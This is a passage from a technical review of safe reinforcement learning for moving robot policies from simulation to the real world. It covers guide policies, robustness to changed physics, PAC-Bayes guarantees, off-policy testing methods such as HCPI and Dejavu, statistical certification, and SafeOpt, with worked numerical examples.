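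For example, suppose that near a certain hazard the guide swerves with probability 0.5 and drives straight on with probability 0.05. The logarithms are −0.69 and −3.00. With β = 1, driving straight on has to earn 2.3 units more task reward than swerving before the student prefers it. Once the student is reliably within budget and β has fallen to 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. The pressure to imitate therefore falls automatically as the student becomes safer, without a schedule set in advance.

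### Who acts at each step

Imitation takes time to work, and a new student is dangerous from its first action. SaGui therefore lets the guide take control according to a rule that Yang and colleagues call *control-switch*. The student begins every episode, and as soon as an action incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.

If the budget is five violations per episode, the student's first violation leaves four. As long as the guide causes no more than four on average after that, the average total stays within budget. The guide therefore has to act safely when it starts from awkward positions as well as usual ones, and it is trained with this aim.

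The rule acts after a violation, so it suits a task with a cost budget but not one in which the first violation could injure someone. A safety filter intervenes earlier, and Yang and colleagues suggest combining filters with a guide in future work.

A cost that rises gradually as danger approaches also lets a teacher take over earlier. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cost for lane changing on a simulated highway. The cost depends on the time a car would need to cover the gap to a nearby vehicle. If that time should be at least two seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s should keep 40 m away, and a gap of 30 m gives a cost of 0.25. The teacher, trained without the reward for the final task, takes over when the cost passes a threshold. The threshold changes with the student's recent safety record, so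 that a safer student gets more freedom. The student crashed 75 percent less often than one trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, and drove 6.9 percent faster on average. PPO-Lagrangian had no teacher, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of the moving threshold from the benefit of having a teacher.

Yang and colleagues tried a second rule for SaGui that lowers the guide's share of control by a fixed amount after each round of training. This rule gave the student too little practice of its own at the start and did not keep the robot safe in the two harder of their three test tasks.

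Whichever rule applies, some of the student's training data come from the guide's actions, which the student might rarely take itself. SaGui corrects for this by weighting each example by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If the student would choose an action with probability 0.1 and the guide chose it with probability 0.5, the example gets a weight of 0.2. SaGui keeps the weights between 0.1 and 2 so that a few unusual examples cannot dominate.

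### How to measure a safe transfer

Yang and colleagues judge a transfer by comparing the student with an agent that learns the same task from scratch. They use four measures:

- The *safety jump-start* is the difference in cost during the first episodes.
- The difference in *time to safety* is how much sooner the student's cost comes within the budget.
- The *return jump-start* is the difference in reward during the first episodes.
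- The difference in *time to optimum* is how much sooner the student reaches its best performance.

The last two are fair comparisons only between methods that stay safe, because an agent that ignores the hazards may well collect more reward at first.

The tests took place in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or touching fragile vases. The easiest task had one hazard and a fixed goal. The second had a car-like robot, four hazards, four vases and a goal that moved between episodes. In the third, eight hazards, a vase and the goal all moved between episodes. The limits were 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps respectively per episode of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

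Agents that learned from scratch with CPO or SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the safety limit at the start of every task, and in the hardest task they never became safe. Pre-training them in the controlled environment with a reward for movement did not make them safe in the new task and sometimes made the final policy worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that a policy fitted to one reward adapts poorly to another. This result is the main reason to train a separate student instead of retraining the guide.

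Only SaGui with control-switch and Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) stayed within budget throughout training. EGPO had a large advantage because its expert had already learned the real task. It earned a high reward from the beginning, and SaGui soon caught up. When the researchers tested the students alone, SaGui's were safe and performed well in all three tasks, but EGPO's were not safe.

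Further tests on the easiest task examined what each part of SaGui contributes. When only the guide acted, training was safe but the student did not learn a good, safe policy. The student eventually became safe when it acted alone, but it exceeded the budget early in training. It learned faster when the imitation bonus was tied to the multiplier than when the bonus was fixed or shrank on a schedule, though this choice made no difference to safety.

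These comparisons leave out the guide's own training. With it included, learning a single task could take more practice in total than learning without a guide, although most of that practice takes place where violations do no harm. The guide's training adds less practice per student as more students share the guide.

### What the laboratory has to preserve

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide stays safe after the move if the information missing from the laboratory, such as the position of the goal, makes no difference to future cost. They use a mapping that removes this information from each real state. If two real states look the same after the mapping, the same action must lead to the same expected cost in both. They state this condition for every policy, but the theorem requires it only for policies that, like the guide, cannot observe what the mapping removes.

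Under this condition, any policy has the same expected cost in the laboratory and in the real environment. The proof imagines a robot that spends its first *T* steps in the laboratory and the rest in the real world, and shows that adding one more laboratory step never changes the expected total. If the laboratory budget is no larger than the real one, a guide that is safe in the laboratory is therefore safe outside it:

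$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{guide}})=C_{\text{lab}}(\pi_{\text{guide}})\le d_{\text{lab}}\le d_{\text{real}}.$$

The theorem covers only the guide. During training, the student's safety depends on the takeover rule, and afterwards on how well the student has learned.

The condition still holds if the goal moves to another corner of a warehouse, because the robot's stopping distance stays the same, but adding a load breaks it. Suppose the guide trained with an empty robot that can slow down at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. The guide learned to start braking 1.2 m from a shelf, which leaves 0.2 m to spare. The real task is to carry crates of water, and with a full load the robot slows at only 1 m/s² and needs 2 m to stop. The guide cannot observe the load, so it still brakes at 1.2 m, and the robot hits the shelf at about 1.3 m/s.

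The student would soon incur a cost in this warehouse and hand over to the guide, which would also crash. Imitation makes this worse because the multiplier rises with every violation and pushes the student harder towards the guide's mistaken behaviour. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the costs or the movements that actions produce change, training in the laboratory may provide no useful information about safety.

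### Guides for changed physics

The condition that the laboratory preserves everything relevant to cost will rarely hold exactly, because some reality gap is nearly always present. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) use a weaker condition. The mapping must still keep all the information about cost, but the real physics may differ from the laboratory's. They assume only that the possible real physics form a bounded set, so no two possibilities are infinitely far apart.

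Their theorem then states that there is some distance δ such that, if the guide is safe under every version of the laboratory's physics within δ of the original, it is safe under all the possible real physics. The proof takes δ to be the distance from the laboratory's physics to the furthest possible real physics, so all the possibilities lie within δ.

In the warehouse, δ would have to be large enough to cover a robot that brakes half as well. A guide that was safe for all such robots would start braking at least 2 m from the shelf. The theorem does not specify δ, and the engineers cannot measure it because they have no access to the real environment while the guide is training. If δ is large, there may also be no guide that is safe everywhere and still useful.

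*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a more definite bound for a narrower class of machines, in which a policy trained on a simplified model sends commands to an inner controller that the model leaves out. The guaranteed probability of staying safe up to a given time is lower when the inner controller follows commands less closely, and it also depends on how abruptly the policy changes them. Engineers can compensate by training the policy under a stricter safety constraint than the one they need.

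Zubia and colleagues make the guide robust by interfering with its actions during training, on the view that a change in mass or friction acts much like a disturbance to the robot's movements. They try three kinds of interference:

1. A bonus for randomness encourages the guide to vary its actions.
2. Random noise replaces part of each action. With a noise weight α of 0.29, the robot carries out 71 percent of the guide's command plus 29 percent of a random one.
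3. An adversary, a second policy that learns to cause as much cost as possible, supplies the disturbance instead.

Stronger interference should protect against larger changes in physics, but no general formula connects α with δ. The researchers therefore tested the guides in simulation under 64 combinations of mass and friction, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times the training values. The table shows the total cost in the worst combination and the average over all 64 for some of the guides trained with random noise.

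| Noise weight α | One hazard (budget 5): worst, average | Five hazards (budget 8): worst, average | Eight hazards and eight vases (budget 25): worst, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805, 317 | 863, 269 | 537, 89 |
| 0.12 | 874, 438 | 843, 179 | 90, 34 |
| 0.23 | 2, 0.2 | 91, 22 | 286, 127 |
| 0.29 | 3, 0.1 | 96, 18 | 859, 168 |

Two of the guides in the one-hazard task met the theorem's requirement over the whole range. In the other two tasks, no guide in the published results stayed within budget even on average, whichever kind of interference it trained with. The costs also fluctuate as α rises. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained too few guides to identify the best noise weight, and can say only that some guides are far more robust than others.

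Even a robust guide can fail to make its student safer. Zubia and colleagues define the safety jump-start as the percentage change in cost, relative to an agent learning from scratch, that a guided student shows in the first round of training. Any cost below the budget is counted as equal to the budget. If the agent learning from scratch has a cost of 100 and the guided student has a cost of 20, the jump-start is −80 percent. A value close to −100 percent means that the guided student was safe from the beginning, and a positive value means that the guide increased the cost.

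In the one-hazard task, the guide trained with α = 0.29 never had a cost above 3.2 when it acted alone. But under the least favourable physics, a student that sampled its actions from a learned distribution had a jump-start of +195 percent with this guide, meaning that its first-round cost was almost three times that of learning from scratch. For a student that always chose the same action in a given state, apart from added noise, the worst jump-start was −63 percent. The researchers point out that a guide that does nothing is safe under any physics but useless for teaching, and that a guide that takes some risks may lead to fewer violations overall. Engineers would therefore have to test the guide with the kind of student it will teach.

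The most encouraging result comes from the task with five hazards, under the physics that had proved hardest, where the robot was 50 percent heavier and friction was halved. A student with the α = 0.29 guide was safe almost from the start and earned much more reward early in training than a student with an ordinary SaGui guide. This comparison covers only two guides in one simulated setting.

### A stage between simulation and reality

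In SaGui, the student's first experience of the real environment is also its first attempt at the task. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2022) adds a stage before deployment, modelled on the test tracks and mock warehouses that companies use before releasing a machine. The robot learns general skills in a wide range of simulated rooms ("Sim"), practises in rooms much like those it will work in ("Lab"), and is then deployed ("Real"). In all three stages, its task is to find its way to a target using a camera.

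The robot has a performance policy, which learns from the task reward, and a fallback policy, which learns to stay away from obstacles. A reachability filter switches to the fallback policy if the proposed action would leave the robot unable to keep at least a chosen distance from every obstacle.

Both policies train together in Sim. At first, the fallback chooses every action and the filter is off, because a filter with untrained estimates would be useless. The performance policy gradually takes over choosing actions, and the filter operates more and more often. By the end, the performance policy is training under the conditions it will meet in the Lab.

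The performance policy also receives a new list of random numbers for each run. Training rewards it for behaving in recognisably different ways depending on the draw, so one draw may lead the robot round the left of a table and another round the right. In the Lab, the networks stay fixed and fine-tuning adjusts only how likely each draw is, so that the robot favours behaviours that suit the new rooms. The filter stays on throughout.

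Hsu and colleagues compared this method with two earlier ones, SQRL and Recovery RL, whose safety estimates learn only from whether a collision occurred. Their filter learns from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it also learns from near misses. Across five Lab settings, it reduced violations during fine-tuning by 4 to 77 percent. In three simpler settings, skipping the Sim stage of training increased violations in the Lab by 60, 11 and 65 percent, and skipping the Lab stage increased the rate of unsuccessful runs afterwards by 16, 8 and 14 percent.

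In rooms with realistic furniture, the robot's success rate depended on the filter's margin. The robot succeeded in 67.8 percent of simulated test runs with a margin of 0.05, 78.6 percent with 0.10 and 76.2 percent with 0.15. With the widest margin, the fallback sometimes steered the robot away from a target near furniture and towards a wall, where it got stuck and collided.

### A guarantee for rooms the robot has never seen

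Success in the Lab rooms may be partly luck, or the result of habits that suit only those rooms. Hsu and colleagues allow for this with a *PAC-Bayes bound*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The bound turns the average result in a sample of rooms into a minimum for the average over all rooms of the same kind:

$$S_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ S_{\text{lab}}-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)+\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

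*S*<sub>lab</sub> is the success rate in the *N* Lab rooms, where a run with a collision counts as a failure, and *S*<sub>new</sub> is the expected success rate in new rooms. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the distribution of random draws before fine-tuning, and *P* is the distribution afterwards. The term KL(*P* ‖ *P*<sub>0</sub>) measures how much the two differ and penalises fitting the policy to the Lab rooms. δ, which is unrelated to the distance in the robust transfer theorem, is the probability that the sample of rooms was misleading enough for the bound to fail. Hsu and colleagues set it to 1 percent.

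The guaranteed success rate depends heavily on the number of rooms. If the robot succeeds in 80 percent of Lab runs and the KL term is 5, the formula guarantees a success rate of 4 percent with 10 rooms, 55 percent with 100 and 72 percent with 1,000. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the formula. In their densely furnished setting, the guaranteed rate rose from 40.2 percent with 100 rooms to 62.3 percent with 1,000. They advise using at least a few hundred rooms.

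The Lab in this study was a second, more realistic simulation, because few university groups could furnish several hundred rooms and let a robot practise in each. Collisions during fine-tuning therefore did no damage, and the study does not show how the filter would perform if the Lab stage used a real machine. Hsu and colleagues expect companies with test warehouses or large vehicle fleets to be able to run this stage on real machines.

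The bound holds whatever the rooms look like, as long as the Lab rooms and the real rooms are drawn independently from the same distribution. It applies to the average over rooms, so a robot with a guaranteed success rate of 70 percent could still fail every time in a particular kitchen.

### Thirty runs on a four-legged robot

Hsu and colleagues tested the result on a Ghost Spirit, a four-legged robot with a camera, in ten furnished places in a university building. They compared it with SQRL and with a policy that had the same random draws and fine-tuning but no filter. They ran each policy three times in each place. "Safe" in the table means that the robot did not collide, whether or not it reached the target.

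| Result | With filter | No filter | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success rate | 70.1% | 29.7% | – |
| Success in new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Success on the real robot | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Guaranteed safety rate | 70.8% | 30.4% | – |
| Safety in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Safety on the real robot | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

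The filter more than doubled the guaranteed rates, and every measured rate was above its guarantee. Four collisions in 30 runs are consistent with a true collision rate between about 4 and 31 percent, even if the three runs in each place are treated as independent. The researchers also chose the ten places because they resembled the Lab rooms, but the bound requires places drawn at random.

In three of the 30 filtered runs, all in the same place, the robot neither collided nor reached the target, because the fallback kept turning it away from the middle of a room cluttered with desks. When Hsu and colleagues halved the filter's margin, the robot reached the target. They conclude that the margin should adapt to each place, but the bound does not cover a policy whose margin is changed after the Lab stage.

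A guaranteed safety rate of 71 percent permits a collision in almost three runs out of ten, which would be far too many in a home. The robot's actual safety rate was about 79 percent in simulation. More Lab rooms would bring the guarantee closer to the actual rate, but raising the actual rate would take a better policy or fallback. Rooms unlike those in the Lab are a separate problem. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a later study of filters for legged robots, describes methods that pair a task policy with a learned fallback as very safe within the conditions they trained for but vulnerable outside them.

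## Testing a policy before it is allowed to act

A robot that has completed a few trials without an accident may still be dangerous. Suppose its policy fails in a fraction *p* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* failure-free runs, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

$$p\ \le\ 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
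|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a robot succeeds in all ten test runs, engineers can rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs, they need 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, they need about 4,700 in total. The test runs must also resemble the robot's later work, because 3,000 runs on a dry floor are poor evidence of how it will perform on a wet one.

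Testing on this scale can do harm. If the policy fails once in 100 runs, 2,995 runs will include about 30 accidents. Engineers can avoid those accidents by judging the candidate policy from data that the baseline policy has already produced, or by running the trials in a simulator.

### Judging a candidate from the baseline's data

A baseline that chooses its actions with some randomness will sometimes do what the candidate would have done. *Importance weighting* uses this overlap. It gives each recorded run a weight, which is the probability of the run's actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the baseline:

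$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{candidate}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose a warehouse robot passes two crossings on each delivery, and each fast crossing has a cost of 1. The baseline crosses fast 20 percent of the time and the candidate 40 percent. Each fast crossing multiplies the run's weight by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each slow one multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The table shows what 100 baseline runs would typically contain.

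| Crossings | Runs | Cost per run | Weight | Total weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| One fast, one slow | 32 | 1 | 1.5 | 48 |
| Slow, slow | 64 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0 |

The weighted costs add up to 80, or 0.8 per run, calculated without running the candidate on the robot. This is exactly the candidate's expected cost, since it makes two crossings and takes each one fast 40 percent of the time. The baseline's cost is 0.4 per run.

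The calculation doesn't require a model of the warehouse, because the warehouse responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the probabilities of those responses cancel out of the ratio. Engineers do need to know how likely each policy is to choose each action, and the baseline must at least sometimes take each action the candidate might take. For example, if the baseline never crosses fast, its records contain no information about fast crossings.

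### Why the weights become unstable

The weight multiplies one ratio per action, so small differences between the policies build up over a long run. With 20 crossings instead of two, a typical baseline run has four fast crossings and a weight of 0.16. The average weight is still 1 because rare runs have very large weights. A run with 20 fast crossings would have a weight of about a million.

The instability grows quickly as the policies diverge. If the candidate crosses fast 30 percent of the time, the standard deviation of the weight after 20 crossings is about 1.5. At 40 percent it is about 9, and at 60 percent about 1,000. At that point, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the data include one of the rare runs.

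Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured this on a simple benchmark in which an underpowered car must drive out of a valley. They recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps, scaled each run's reward to between 0 and 1, and then weighted it. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

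Standard bounds allow for that largest possible value, which can make them useless. One such bound was a 95 percent lower bound of −5,831,000 on an average that cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.154 by capping the weighted rewards. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

Capping is harmless when engineers want a lower bound on reward, because it can only lower the estimate. For safety costs, they need an upper bound, and a cap may make a dangerous policy look safe.

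### The trouble with repeated tests

The same three researchers turned their bound into a test for new policies, called HCPI, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). HCPI uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a promising policy. It then tests that policy once on the rest and accepts it only if the lower bound on its performance is high enough.

The split prevents a common statistical mistake. If a test passes a bad policy 5 percent of the time, testing two bad policies on the same data can raise the chance that at least one passes to as much as 10 percent. A search through thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that passes by luck.

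HCPI still has this problem when engineers use it repeatedly. The original paper gave a limit of 2δ on the probability of ever accepting a bad policy, where δ is the error probability of one test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to *k*δ for *k* rounds. With δ = 0.075, the limit is 97.5 percent after 13 rounds and exceeds 100 percent from the 14th, so it no longer guarantees anything.

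HCPI also needs a lot of data. In a test on artificial data similarly prone to extreme values, its strictest bound never failed in 100,000 trials, although it was allowed to fail in 5 percent of them. A bound this cautious will reject many good policies. Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter bounds, but they rely on approximations and may fail more often than intended.

### Dejavu: a test that can stop at any time

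Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess introduced a method called Dejavu in November 2026, in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. It tests an unlimited sequence of candidates trained in simulation, using data from the "production" environment where the policies will work. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline and penalising large departures from it. Then freeze the candidate.
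2. Let the baseline continue its normal work, and record its runs.
3. After each batch of runs, calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost in production.
4. Promote the candidate to be the new baseline if the bound is within the cost budget. Otherwise keep collecting data, up to a limit, and then reject it.

Dejavu multiplies each cost by the weight of the actions up to that moment, because later actions cannot have caused it. It also caps the weight at about 2.7. If *U*<sub>*n*</sub> is the upper bound after *n* runs, the promotion rule is

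$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^{H}c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ d .$$

The second term accounts for costs after the last recorded step, *H*, by assuming that every later step has the maximum cost, *c*<sub>max</sub>. With γ = 0.99, 1,000 recorded steps and a maximum cost of 1, it adds only about 0.004.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. If engineers recalculated it after every batch and stopped as soon as the candidate passed, an unsafe candidate would have many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu's bound holds for every number of runs at once, so engineers can check it as often as they like.

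The method behind it resembles a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is over budget. Scale each run's weighted cost to a number *Y* between 0 and 1, and let *m* be the cost budget on the same scale, less the allowance for later costs. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each run changes it to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda\,(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where λ is the size of the bet. Runs that cost less than *m* increase the capital, and runs that cost more reduce it. If the candidate's true average cost is *m* or higher, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α to at most α. Promoting the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α is equivalent to the promotion rule.

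For example, suppose *m* is 0.2, λ is 0.5 and the permitted error α is 0.0375, so the capital has to reach 26.7. A run with *Y* = 0 multiplies the capital by 1.1, so 35 such runs in a row would be enough to reach it. A run with *Y* = 0.6 multiplies the capital by 0.8, which cancels the gain from a little more than two runs with *Y* = 0.

### An error allowance for endless tests

If every test had the same error probability, the total would eventually exceed one, as it does with HCPI. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total among all future tests. In the simplest schedule, test *k*, counting from zero, receives

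$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

Tangri and Calliess set the total α to 0.075. The first three tests receive 0.0375, 0.0125 and 0.00625, and the sum never exceeds 0.075 however many tests follow. Another 0.025 covers the chance that the initial policy was unsafe, so the probability that Dejavu ever deploys a policy with an expected cost over budget is at most 10 percent.

Later tests are stricter, but the amount of data they need grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of 1/α<sub>*k*</sub>. Under the simplest schedule, the hundredth test would need about 3.6 times as much data as the first for a comparable candidate.

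Dejavu reduces this burden in two ways. After rejecting a candidate, it tests the next one on the data already collected. After promoting a candidate, it passes that test's error allowance on to the next test. This does not weaken the guarantee, because promoting a safe candidate uses none of the permitted error, and promoting an unsafe one is a failure already counted in the guarantee. If every candidate passes, the allowance settles at about 0.048 per test instead of shrinking towards zero.

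The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, because the test uses only production data. A poor simulator wastes time by producing candidates that fail. The guarantee requires that nobody uses the current baseline's production data to train or choose the candidates that will be tested on that data.

Even a good candidate can need many runs before it is promoted. In one benchmark, the cost budget is 5 and each run has 1,000 steps. With an allowance of 0.0375, the paper's formula gives an average of at least 880 runs to promote a candidate whose true cost is 3, and at least 1,750 if it is 4. The baseline can collect this data during normal operation, but improvements arrive slowly.

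### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. The "production" environments were themselves simulated, with different physics from the simulators used for training:

- In HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged robot earns reward for running fast, but each step above 3.21 m/s has a cost of 1. Its motors were 10 to 30 percent stronger in production.
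- In PointGoal, a robot travels to a goal among 16 hazardous areas. Production had stronger motors and a delay of one step before each action took effect.
- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid of 16 tiles and should avoid the icy ones. A move succeeded 50 percent of the time in training and 30 to 40 percent of the time in production.

They compared Dejavu with HCPI, SPiDR (which penalises disagreement between simulators) and CPO (which limits how far each update can exceed the budget). The table lists production data in millions of steps, with the tasks in the same order as above.

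| Method | Source of new policies | Production data | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Learning in production | 10, 10, 1 | Often over budget | Highest |
| Dejavu | Simulation, then a test | 9.6, 8.7, 0.8 | Met its guarantee | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Simulation, no test | 0 | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Production data, then a test | 9.9, 9.9, 1.0 | Safe | Barely improved |

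The table's zero for SPiDR leaves out the production trials that the researchers used to choose its penalty weight for each task. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but it used millions of production steps. At 50 steps per second, 9.6 million steps would take a robot about 53 hours. The two methods can also work together, with SPiDR training the candidate policies and Dejavu testing them.

Twenty training runs are too few to confirm a 10 percent limit by counting. Even if none had deployed an unsafe policy, that result would rule out only rates above about 14 percent. The case for the limit therefore rests mainly on the proof, which relies on an assumption that did not hold in these experiments.

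### When the cap takes effect

Dejavu's proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap, in which case the average weight after capping is exactly 1. Tangri and Calliess measured this average, which they call the *retained mass*, and found means of 0.80 for HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 for PointGoal and 0.98 for IcyLake. The cap therefore lowered some weights in all three tasks, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to any of them.

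In the crossing example, runs with two fast crossings have a weight of 4. Capping the weights at 2.7 lowers the estimated cost from 0.80 to 0.70. Given enough data, the candidate could then pass with a budget of 0.75, although its true cost is over budget. The retained mass is still 0.95 despite this error in the estimate.

The paper gives a limit on the error that capping can cause:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ c_{\max}\sum_{t<H}\gamma^{t}\,(1-\text{retained mass at step }t).$$

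If the retained mass had its mean value at every step, the limits on the error for the three tasks would be about 20, 8 and 1.3, compared with cost budgets of 5, 8 and 1.4. The error could therefore be about as large as the budget in two tasks and four times as large in HalfCheetahVelocity. These limits assume the maximum cost at every step the cap affects, so the real errors were probably much smaller. The researchers also measured the deployed policies' true costs in separate runs, and Dejavu met its target. For these tasks, those measurements are better evidence of safety than the theorem.

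Engineers could raise the cap, but the test would then need more data. They could also keep each candidate closer to the baseline, which would make each improvement smaller.

Dejavu has other requirements that a real system may not meet. It needs a baseline that is already safe. If engineers cannot establish that from the design, they have to check by running the initial policy in production. The proof also assumes that runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states, and follow physics that never change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously without resets and change over time. Since the budget limits expected cost, a policy that passes may still cause an occasional accident.

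### Testing throughout a region of conditions

When a new machine has no baseline, engineers can test the policy in a simulator. *Statistical model checking* simulates the policy many times, each with a random starting state and random disturbances. If there are enough runs and none fails, engineers can certify with a chosen confidence that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines this test with training. When the test finds a failure, the method adds that scenario to the training set, improves the policy and restarts the test. The paper sets the limit on the failure rate to 1 percent and the confidence to 99 percent. The formula for failure-free trials would then require 459 successes in a row, but the method requires well over 1,000.

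The stricter requirement makes repeated testing less of a problem. A policy that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 0.004 percent chance of completing 1,000 scenarios without a failure, so testers could try about 230 such policies before the chance of wrongly passing at least one reached 1 percent.

The researchers also tested 25 publicly available policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots, checking only whether the robot stayed in a healthy state, such as being upright. Nineteen of the policies failed. Their developers had trained them for high average reward, which a policy can achieve even if the robot occasionally falls.

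A certificate of this kind applies to the conditions the test draws from, so a policy certified over a wider range is more useful. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, therefore enlarge the range during training:

1. Calculate a small region of starting states in which a simple controller is provably safe, assuming an approximate model of the machine.
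2. Train a neural network to act safely from states in that region.
3. Test the network in randomly drawn scenarios, and retrain it on any that it fails.
4. When it passes, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat. Stop when no direction allows further growth.

### Results on a cartpole and a quadrotor

Curcio and colleagues applied the method to a cartpole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, and to a quadrotor. The certified region grew to 6.14 times its original volume for the cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is much larger because its state has twelve dimensions and the cartpole's has four. In both cases, the region became about 57 percent wider per dimension on average.

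The table shows how often policies violated a safety limit in simulation. The researchers trained all versions of soft actor-critic (SAC) with domain randomization.

| Training method | Cartpole, original region | Cartpole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with verification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
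| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a simple controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

A result of 0 percent means the test found no violations. This certifies a failure rate of at most 1 percent, but one failure in 100 flights would still be far too many for most aircraft.

The new method also used much more computing power. Training took 1.5 to 2.5 hours for the cartpole and 14 to 32 hours for the quadrotor, each on 1,000 processor cores. The SAC versions took about 4 and 10 hours, respectively, on a single, faster core. Part of the difference in safety may come from this extra computation.

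The researchers tested the verified policies on real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. A version trained with noise in its sensors and motors brought the cart to rest in less than two seconds from every starting position, while the simple controller usually needed more than 18 seconds. The noise-trained policy also flew the quadrotor along its course with the smallest average error, while the simple controller failed when the fan was on.

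These tests also showed that a certificate may mean little outside the simulator that produced it. The policies from the first stage of training had passed the same statistical test, but only for the small original region, and none completed the course in a more detailed simulator of the quadrotor. The policies from the final stage did, and Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the certified region is a practical sign of readiness for the real machine. That is plausible, because a policy that can recover from more situations can tolerate larger modelling errors. But they tested the idea on only two machines, and the certificate does not limit how far reality may differ from the simulator. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that statistical evidence in general does not hold outside its stated assumptions or the conditions that its data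 cover.

A certificate also applies only to the exact policy that passed. Engineers often compress a trained network to fit on a small chip, but Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* that compressing a network after verification invalidates the guarantee. They instead trained and verified networks that were tiny from the start, needing only 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory. A policy that keeps learning after its release also changes, so it needs a new test after every update.

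## Continuing to learn on the real system

Fully testing a policy after every update takes too long if the policy changes every day. To let a machine keep learning after deployment, engineers need safeguards that hold while the policy is changing. They can confine the machine to a region that its own measurements show to be safe, and expand that region over time. They can also train a separate policy to rescue the machine when it gets into trouble, or have a person block dangerous actions and answer the machine's questions.

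### Growing a certified region

Many methods that start in a small safe region and enlarge it descend from SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt tunes the settings of a controller on a working machine. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes how it works on a small drone:

1. Start with settings that already fly the drone safely, and fix the lowest acceptable performance score.
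2. Fly the drone and measure its score. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates the score of every other setting. Its margin of error is small near settings the drone has tried and large far from them.
3. Treat a setting as safe only if its estimated score minus the margin of error is acceptable.
4. Among the safe settings, consider those that might beat the best one so far and those whose test might add new settings to the safe group. Try the one with the most uncertain score, then repeat from step 2.

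Suppose the lowest acceptable score is 50, and an untried setting has an estimated score of 70 with a margin of 30. The pessimistic estimate is 40, so SafeOpt does not try the setting. If flights with similar settings reduce the margin to 15, the pessimistic estimate rises to 55 and SafeOpt may try it.

*GoSafe* (2021) points out that SafeOpt can miss the best setting overall because it finds only the best one connected to the initial safe group. If settings 1 to 3 and 6 to 8 are safe but the drone crashes with those in between, SafeOpt will not reach 7 starting from 2, however much better 7 is.

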